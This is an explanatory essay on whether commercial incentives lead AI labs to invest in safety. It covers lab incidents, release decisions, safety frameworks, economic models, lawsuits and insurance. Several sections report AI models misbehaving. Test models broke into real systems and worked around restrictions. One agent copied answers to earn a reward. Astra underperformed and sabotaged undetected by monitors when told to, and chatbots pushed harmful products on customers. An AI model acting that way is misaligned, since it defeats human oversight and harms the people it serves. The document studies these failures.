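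The decision on 27 June looks like a plain error of judgement, but OpenAI's research practice made such an error more likely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on the largest training runs. The company had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Its training may also have encouraged the behaviour. Axios describes an agent that copied an answer it was supposed to work out and received a reward for completing the task.

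It is harder to blame a launch date. Of the two models involved, the one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI was not selling, and no customer was waiting for the test result. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated that model.

Commercial pressure could still have contributed less directly. OpenAI now monitors much more of its research, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It also blames the new security rules for "great cost and delays to frontier research". A lab in a close race has a reason to put off such expenses until something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible and fits David Robinson's complaint about a company that learns by trial and error, but nobody has published evidence that OpenAI considered stronger monitoring before the breach and rejected it to save money.

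### Anthropic's incidents

About a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic admitted to a similar problem. Some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

That was a plain error, but it explains only how the models got online. In a later assessment, Anthropic edited the record of one incident to add stronger signs that the systems under attack were real. Claude Mythos 5 still went ahead with the attack, while acknowledging that it might do real harm. In the models' defence, Anthropic pointed out that they never went beyond the exercise they were given, never hid what they did, and in some cases tried to stop.

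Anthropic reported a broader set of incidents on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July one of the company's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police had marked the tip as spam, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

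Anthropic judged the overall effect to be minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It could have done this earlier with modest effort, since most tests can run on copies of websites. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a new classifier that automatically blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment and alerts a person.

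Haiku was already on sale, so nobody can have been rushing to finish it. As with OpenAI, the evidence points mainly to careless research practice. The labs had applied their strictest safeguards to products and their most important training runs, and had assumed that tests could not have real consequences.

### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI had a chance to behave differently with its next major model, Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out its approach to safety. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding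 each step.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| After the July breach | Paused some frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Slowed Astra's development and release |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and announced a revision of its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Rated Astra "critical" and judged its safeguards sufficient |
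| 3 September | Released Astra as GPT-6 Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own framework required the company to slow down until it had the right safeguards. This is a documented case of a lab's rules delaying a valuable product. But OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after the announcement and had never given a launch date, so outsiders can't tell how late it was.

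The company did use the time to improve the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, which gave the models hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. About one in twelve of the forbidden hacking requests still got through Astra's refusals, so OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking features for a small group of testers.

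Astra did worse than the earlier Sol in one respect. Staff check the models' written reasoning for harmful plans, and Astra's was less likely to reveal them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to underperform on a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and that it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stressed that it had instructed Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol overall.

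OpenAI knew all this before launch, and people outside the company knew some of it. Forlini mentions that two days before the release, The Information published an article about concerns over whether anyone could monitor Astra properly. OpenAI wrote that it took the trend seriously, and released the model anyway. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was even better at evading monitors in some tests, according to system card passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

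Whether OpenAI was right depends on how much weight one gives to monitoring. Slightly weaker monitoring may be acceptable if Astra really is better behaved. But the evidence of good behaviour comes from tests, and monitoring is supposed to catch a model that behaves well only in tests. OpenAI's framework made the company slow down for hacking skills because it defined a threshold for them. The framework had no comparable rule about how much monitoring ability the company could lose.

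### Reporting in late 2026

OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of release, so its reporting was much better than Google's or xAI's in 2025. Its public list of later changes shows that it updated some of the alignment tests on 22 September and, a week later, added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra (OpenAI, 2026). An appendix is reasonable if a new product adds little risk of its own, but an agent that works all day without supervision probably adds some, even if the underlying model hasn't changed.

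*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. At that pace, a lab can't spend six months testing each model unless it tests many at once. It may not need that long for each one, since closely related models can share much of the testing. Google at first opened one of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, only to selected users.

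*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have promised the White House that they will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The promise is little evidence about the quality of xAI's testing today, because OpenAI and Anthropic also made it and have had safety teams for years.

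### Models that labs delayed, restricted or weakened

Labs can respond to a dangerous model in several ways short of cancelling it, and the easiest is to restrict who can use it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too powerful to release widely. The worry was not just marketing, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real systems a few months later. Still, a reputation for dangerous power may well attract business customers, and critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity when it made a similar claim about GPT-2.

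Anthropic has since turned the restriction into a regular practice. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that do security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic can still sell the model to nearly everyone, so the practice costs it relatively little and is likely to survive commercial pressure. However, the practice depends on Fable's safeguards, because a person who gets around them has access to much the same abilities as a Mythos customer.

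The Chinese lab Moonshot could not rely on that method for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It planned to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and anyone who downloads a model can remove its filters. Moonshot therefore removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

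Moonshot gave up a commercial advantage, as many customers want a model that is good at security work. But it kept most of the new model's improvement. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, and the new one would have gained 57.5 points, of which Moonshot gave up 9.5, or about a sixth. Somebody with enough skill and computing power could also train the missing knowledge back in. The example is more encouraging about Moonshot's willingness to sacrifice performance for safety than about how much safer this made the model.

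Delaying a release outright costs a company more. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra around the start of October after it failed the company's safety tests, and released GPT-6.2 Astra about six weeks later. This was the second delay to OpenAI's most important product that year, after the summer's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public during the summer pause, when a company has particular reason to appear fast-growing.

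Anthropic, which has the more cautious reputation, insisted that month that it did not need to pause. It argued that its models were safe enough if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. By then Claude had sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The tip did almost no damage, so it doesn't refute the claim. But Anthropic's confidence depended partly on its knowledge of what its models were doing, which was incomplete.

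Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause. She argued that the length of a delay matters less than whether a lab gives itself enough time to meet a reasonable standard. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused. If he is right, commercial pressure partly favoured safety, because a lab that loses its best researchers falls behind. He added that how long such efforts last would depend partly on market pressure.

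### What the safety frameworks require

At OpenAI, an internal group of safety staff advises on whether a model's safeguards meet the company's Preparedness Framework. The leaders who accept or reject this advice are also responsible for the launch, and a board committee oversees them. Outsiders can hold the leaders to the framework, but the leaders can also change it.

OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report on shorter tests. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a new clause that lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks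 had really changed, say publicly that it was relaxing its safeguards, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

A sensible argument for such a clause is that OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding a model that can help design a biological weapon if a rival has already released an equally capable one to the public. But two labs with the same clause can each cite the other to justify lowering their standards, and the first to do so lets the others follow. The clause's conditions make this harder, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them. OpenAI did not invoke the clause to release Astra. On 18 August, while it was judging Astra by the existing framework, it said it would revise the framework again.

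In February 2026, Anthropic removed an unconditional promise to pause development from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy set out the safeguards each level of capability would require, and that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not provide them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen", so Anthropic dropped the promise before keeping it would have meant stopping while others continued.

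Instead, Anthropic makes commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The last row of the table is not in the policy but follows from the other rows.

| Situation, as Anthropic judges it | What it promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has a clear lead over every rival | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
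| All close rivals can make such a case | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| One rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | Nothing specific |

Commercial pressure is strongest in the last situation, which is probably the one Anthropic is in. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google overtake each other every few weeks, and it would be hard to show that all three have contained catastrophic risk. In the policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even when none of its commitments applies. Anthropic may be sincere, but its safety staff can't use this statement to insist on a delay.

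Anthropic argues that a modest promise it will keep is better than a stronger one it would break under pressure. The new policy also requires more disclosure, which gives outsiders more information than a pause that never happens. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, show the complete version to at least 200 employees, and admit when it considers a model dangerous in absolute terms.

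The policy's history gives some reason to worry about small changes too. The log kept by Anthropic (2026) shows that on 14 May 2025 the company excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats covered by one of its security standards. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under that standard. It applied the standard as a precaution, without having determined whether the model required it. Anthropic justified the exclusion by saying that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger was misuse by many users. That may be correct, but Anthropic can't expect outsiders to take its word for it when it made the change so soon before a launch.

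Anthropic similarly narrowed its threshold for automated AI research in July 2026. It decided not to count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. This reading is reasonable because Anthropic wanted to detect runaway acceleration, but the company adopted it four months before telling investors that it might meet the threshold imminently.

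### Boards, trusts and outside evaluators

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the safety and security committee that now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI set up the committee's powers in 2024, The Decoder reported that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Fortune (November 2025), carrying an Associated Press interview with Kolter, described the committee as a four-person panel with the authority to halt releases. Kolter said its remit included mental health as well as catastrophic risks.

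Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI's statements of 18 August and 1 September explain Astra's delay at length without mentioning the committee. The committee may have pressed for the delay in private, or managers may have acted first because they knew it could intervene. If the committee never uses its power in public, outsiders cannot tell whether it influences releases or approves whatever it sees.

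At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve each risk report and the plans that depend on it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the report first.

This safeguard is well chosen because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument especially tempting. It works only if the two executives admit how much they rely on the argument. In April 2026 the trust also gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic must consult the trust on changes to the policy itself but doesn't need its consent, so the board could approve a weaker rule over the trust's objections. The trust's main defence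 would be its right to elect most of the board.

There is no publicly documented case of the trust stopping or delaying a model. The same is true of the outside evaluators who now work inside the labs, though they started only recently. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's similar arrangement with METR and three other organisations began in November.

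The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because an examiner who finds a serious problem reports to a regulator that can order the bank to stop, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. Publication can influence a company if customers, staff or lawmakers react to it, and evaluators who are present during training can raise a problem before the company has announced a launch. But the company still decides whether to release the model. Amodei wrote in November that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and none of these arrangements requires them to.

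OpenAI postponed the launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 because US officials were examining whether it posed a security risk. DW reported that the company released the model some weeks later, after technical tests and talks between its executives and the White House.

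## Whether customers, courts and governments make safety pay

Governments can hold up a launch, as US officials did with GPT-5.6, but they rarely intervene in a lab's daily decisions. Most of the time, a lab compares the cost of safety work with its own gain from it, even though much of the benefit may go to other people.

### Benefits that go to other people

Suppose a lab spends s dollars on safety and society gains 2k√s, where k measures how effective the spending is. The square root means each extra dollar does less good than the one before. One more dollar brings a benefit of k/√s, so society should want the lab to spend more until that benefit has fallen to one dollar, at s = k².

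Suppose a lab has spent s dollars on safety, and an extra dollar would produce a benefit of k/√s, where k is a constant. A lab that captures only a share θ of that benefit, for example through loyal customers or avoided lawsuits, gains θk/√s from the extra dollar. It stops spending when that gain falls to one dollar, at s = (θk)².

| Share of the benefit the lab captures (k = 10) | Safety spending | Total benefit | Benefit minus spending |
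| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 50% | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| 10% | 1 | 20 | 19 |

A lab that captures half the benefit of its safety spending will spend a quarter as much as it would if it captured the full benefit. Society loses less than three-quarters of the benefit, because the first dollars do the most good. But some safeguards protect little until they are complete. A test environment with one open connection to the internet may fail to contain a model, so a quarter of the necessary spending could buy almost no protection.

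A lab probably bears the smallest share of the harm when the harm is catastrophic, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If an accident did $20 trillion of damage and bankrupted a lab worth $1 trillion, the lab's owners would bear 5% of the loss. By the formula, the lab would spend 0.25% of what society would want. That fairly describes what the share price alone would encourage, but it is too pessimistic about the people in charge, who would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else and may care about it for other reasons.

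The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a market failure in which companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread across many people, appear late or are hard to trace. If someone uses an AI system to make a sexual image of a woman without her consent, she is harmed but may never have been a customer. Even when she can sue, it may be unclear who is to blame, since one company may have trained the model, another built the app, and a user typed the request. Competition adds to the problem because a lab that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Several labs have adopted safety measures voluntarily, but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well these work in the long term.

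### One lab selling to competing businesses

Profit may give a lab more reason to invest in safety when it sells to other companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market where one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or a regulator fines it, but neither directly harms the provider.

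The companies make their decisions in order, and each maximises its own profit:

1. The provider decides how much data to collect for safety training.
2. It bargains separately with each firm over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

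c = a + b/N^β, with N = k + n^ρ

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive accidents are, and N is the effective amount of safety data, which combines the firm's own data, k, with the provider's, n. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general safety data help a travel agency less than its own records do. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as the data grow.

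Tsoy finds that competition generally makes firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so part of the profit it gains is profit they lose. But fiercer competition doesn't always lead to more safety, because it also cuts the profits that make such spending worthwhile.

The provider also has a reason to invest, even if nobody blames it for accidents, because it can charge more for a safer model. But it has to share the extra value with the firms. If it has half the bargaining power, charges by subscription, and ρ is one half, it collects roughly a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms also do some safety training. This is the same fraction as in the simple example above.

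In that case the agencies make up the shortfall themselves. Their chatbots may be just as safe, but each agency pays to repeat work that the provider could have done once for all of them. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider for a safer model, but they don't do this because each one negotiates alone.

Rules can increase safety in this market. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for either the provider or the firms never reduces total safety investment, though a very strict one may lead firms not to use AI or drive the provider out of the market. Fines can increase safety by making accidents more expensive. If β is 1, the safety level the firms choose grows with the square root of b, the cost of an accident, so doubling that cost increases their effective safety data by about 41%.

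Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. He also assumes identical firms, a single provider, perfect enforcement of the rules, and safety training that never makes the AI less useful. The model's main measure of welfare omits the harm that accidents do to consumers, so firms that spend "too much" on safety by this measure may still be spending too little for the public. The results are mathematical and show what could happen in such a market, not how much real businesses pay. They still suggest that labs with business customers have a commercial reason to prevent the errors those customers have to pay for.

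### A race with one winner

The incentives are much worse if the first lab to build a very powerful AI wins everything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between n teams. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

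A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled anyone is, including themselves, and all teams start at the same safety level. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to it. On the other side, the team adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

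se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table applies the paper's formulas to the case μ = 1.

| Chance of disaster (μ = 1) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Every team knows everyone's skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
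| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely in all of these cases, and more teams usually do too. But if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then likely to be a skilled team that had no need to take risks. Teams are safest when they know nothing about their chances. When everyone's skill is public, the leader needs only enough of a lead to discourage the second team. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, so it takes no precautions if it has no lead.

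Today's labs are closer to the public case, since independent testers rank new models within days of release. Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model while it has a clear lead also fits the equation fairly well, because the promise no longer applies if Anthropic loses that lead.

These percentages depend on invented values, so they are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues also assumed one race with one prize, and left out customers, courts and regulators. Real labs sell a new AI model every few months and can lose business after an accident. The useful result is that teams in the race model take large risks even though a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for everybody else.

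### Whether business customers pay for reliability

A bank that buys a coding agent can test it first, put its requirements in the contract, and change supplier if the agent deletes a database. It has every reason to do so, because it would bear the loss itself. Anthropic's largest customers spend enough to be demanding. It is hard to say how much of that money is for safety, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is also better at its job. The bank will not pay extra to stop the model from helping terrorists, except perhaps to avoid bad publicity.

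Business customers can also want a less safe model. A shop may prefer a chatbot that sells more, even when the product is wrong for the buyer. *The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested how eight models handle this conflict. In its 32 scenarios, a model sells products such as supplements, investments and holidays, and the most profitable ones carry the greatest risk for the customer. Each scenario had five versions, ranging from one with no sales target to one with instructions that made revenue "the only metric" and banned warnings that might put a customer off.

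One AI model played the customer, and another scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for how far the seller put sales before the customer's safety. Petrova and Burden counted a score of 7 or more as a catastrophic failure.

| Catastrophic failures under the most extreme instructions | All scenarios | Healthcare only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 31% |
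| Mistral Large | 26% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% | 54% |

Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged the customer from asking a doctor. Gemini 3 Pro called a high-sugar supplement perfectly safe for a diabetic. The models were no more careful in the more dangerous scenarios, and five of the eight behaved significantly worse. In a few cases, a model wrote in its reasoning that it should refuse, then made the sale anyway.

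The customers were simulated, and few shops would write instructions as blunt as the most extreme ones tested. But some failures occurred under mild instructions. Grok, told only to help customers and mention premium products where appropriate, coached an influencer on selling a "natural insulin alternative" to people with type 1 diabetes, who die without insulin. A severe failure occurred even under instructions that put customers' safety first, so commercial pressure can't explain every case.

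Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with no catastrophic failures, but it was also the judge. Petrova and Burden compared its scores with scores from other models and from people, and found almost no bias in its own favour. The labs have since replaced most of these models, so the ranking is out of date, but it still shows that a lab can train a model to resist such instructions.

The two most resistant models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell heavily to businesses, so protecting a client's customers evidently doesn't ruin sales. A cautious retailer might even pay more for that protection to avoid lawsuits. But a retailer that wants a model to sell more aggressively can go to another supplier, and shoppers usually don't know which model they're talking to.

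### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024, Sam Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", but OpenAI later decided to sell advertising in ChatGPT. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) connects his change of mind to internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026.

On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the United States on the free version of ChatGPT and the $8-a-month plan. It promised to label them clearly, separate them from ChatGPT's answers, and keep them away from sensitive subjects.

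Zoë Hitzig resigned the following month, as the advertisements appeared. She had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she accepted that models are expensive to run and that advertising isn't bad in itself. Her New York Times essay compared OpenAI to Facebook.

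She worried most about what people had told ChatGPT. They had confided medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, creating what she called "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports that she saw a serious risk of manipulation if OpenAI built advertising on that archive. She expected the company to follow its rules at first, but thought the money from ads would eventually give it strong reasons to break them.

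Altman defended the advertisements by saying they bring AI to people who can't afford a subscription, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *OpenAI Faces Mounting Criticism as ChatGPT Introduces Advertising*. This is a real benefit, because without some other income a lab has to limit what free users get or ask investors to cover the cost. But the defence doesn't answer Hitzig's question about how advertising would affect OpenAI's later decisions.

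Advertising can make extra messages profitable. Someone on a $20 subscription pays the same for ten messages a month as for a thousand, and every answer costs the company money, so the company wants that person to use the product enough to renew, and no more. If advertisements brought in two cents per message and an answer cost one cent, each extra message would earn the company a cent, and a chatbot that kept people talking would earn more than one that solved their problem at once.

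OpenAI could keep all its promises about labels and separation and still respond to this incentive. Managers would only have to choose the version of ChatGPT that people used for longer in A/B tests, and no advertiser would need to influence an answer.

Two things weaken advertising's incentive to increase engagement. Advertisers pay most to reach people who are about to buy something, so a person comparing hotels is worth more to them than one who chats all night. And if OpenAI keeps advertisements away from sensitive subjects, a long conversation about loneliness earns nothing directly, though it may bring the user back the next day to ask about hotels. Advertising still probably rewards engagement more than subscriptions do, but its effect depends heavily on which conversations carry advertisements. A subscription company can also chase engagement, as OpenAI did with its growth target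 of October 2025, before ChatGPT carried advertisements.

### Character.AI

Character.AI's whole business was conversation with invented characters, which served its users as friends, confidants and romantic partners. Many of the users were teenagers. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the characters. His family sued, and other families followed. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* mentions several lawsuits over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. In late 2025 the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. It settled several of the lawsuits in early 2026.

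Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" as the reason. The company's accounts suggest that punishment by the courts for an unsafe product was not the main cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's statement to the court.

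| Character.AI's finances | Millions of dollars a month |
| --- | --- |
| Computing power, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing power, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing power, January to August 2026 | about 7.0 |
| Staff pay and benefits, January to August 2026 | about 2.5 |
| Highest revenue from all sources | 5.3 |
| Loss, August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

Even in its best month, Character.ai didn't earn enough to cover its computing costs at the reduced level of 2026, let alone staff and lawyers. It had already switched to cheaper chips and to models published by others, and had cut its staff. Advertising revenue rose fivefold in 13 months, from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month, but this wasn't enough (Rijo 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). By the company's own account, legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler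 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

The lawsuits may have hurt the company beyond its legal bills. A company that loses money every month depends on new investors, and few people want to invest in one that may owe damages to bereaved families. The limits on minors presumably reduced use as well. But many employees left because they doubted that the company could survive, and investors could have reached the same conclusion from the accounts alone. Other AI companies with large losses have kept going because somebody was willing to cover the losses.

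The bankruptcy also created a new safety problem, because a chatbot company's most sensitive asset is what its users have told it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale of the accounts and chat histories. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

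Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, won the auction for the app, its brand and its models in early December. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), put the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Together the two bids were about 5% of the 2023 valuation.

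Character.AI says the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18, but adults' chat histories will move with the app. Withholding the minors' accounts is a real concession, which the attorneys general had pressed for. Both sales still needed a judge's approval, and a hearing was set for 7 and 8 December.

The investors lost nearly everything, which might make the next founder of a companion app more careful. But the case is a poor test of whether lawsuits make safety profitable, because a much safer Character.AI would probably have run out of money too.

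### The lawsuits against OpenAI

OpenAI is a better test because it has far more money. Dozens of people have sued it, many over harms like those that followed conversations with GPT-4o. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court was handling 33 cases together in early December. The families do not yet know whether the law can hold a chatbot's developer responsible, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes.

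Governments are suing OpenAI too. Florida sued in June 2026, British Columbia in September, and eight more US states on 14 October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found that the eight states' complaints shared the same lawyers and long identical passages, and that private plaintiffs filed five more cases that week.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with parental controls. A court may reject the states' claims. If courts accept them, designing a chatbot for engagement will become a legal risk, which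 would offset some of the reward from advertising.

The size of the penalty matters too. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that similar consumer protection claims won $942 million from Meta. OpenAI takes in that much in about nine days. A court can also order a company to change its product, which may hurt it more than the payment, and a trial can make internal messages public. The new protections for teenagers came after many families had sued, so the lawsuits may already have had some effect, though public criticism could also explain them.

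Liability raises the share θ in the first example, but rarely to 100%. If a lab expects to pay for only one in five of the harms it causes, because the other victims don't sue or can't prove the cause, it acts as if it bore 20% of the damage. Lawsuits work best when the victim can be identified and there is a record of the conversation. They are much weaker against a catastrophe, because the lab may have too little money to compensate the victims, or there may be no functioning court to order it to.

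### The argument for insurance

Insurance could turn the risk of a rare disaster into a yearly expense. Suppose a lab has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $50 billion. A fair premium would be $500 million a year. If a safeguard halves the risk and the insurer can verify this, the premium falls by $250 million, and the lab has a reason to pay up to that much a year for the safeguard. Managers who find it hard to measure the disasters they prevent, the problem in the multitask model, could measure the fall in the premium instead.

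Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets out when insurance is likely to improve safety. To reduce the claims they pay, insurers can audit a company, refuse to cover it until it improves, fund safety research, and lobby for stricter rules. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning people take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage. Insurance makes the world safer only if the insurer's efforts reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it.

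Trout sees less to gain from insurance against small accidents involving a company's own customers, because a company that hurts its customers already loses business. Trout expects more from insurance against catastrophes that harm outsiders. The market does little to prevent these catastrophes, companies can't pay for them in full, and confident founders of young companies tend to underestimate them. One lab's accident could also damage the whole industry's reputation, so each lab has an interest in how the others behave but can't act on it alone.

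Trout doesn't think the market will produce such insurance by itself, since ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophes. He proposes a narrow law requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophic risks. Ideally a single specialised insurer, perhaps owned jointly by the labs, would cover them all. The law would not let a lab insure itself through a subsidiary.

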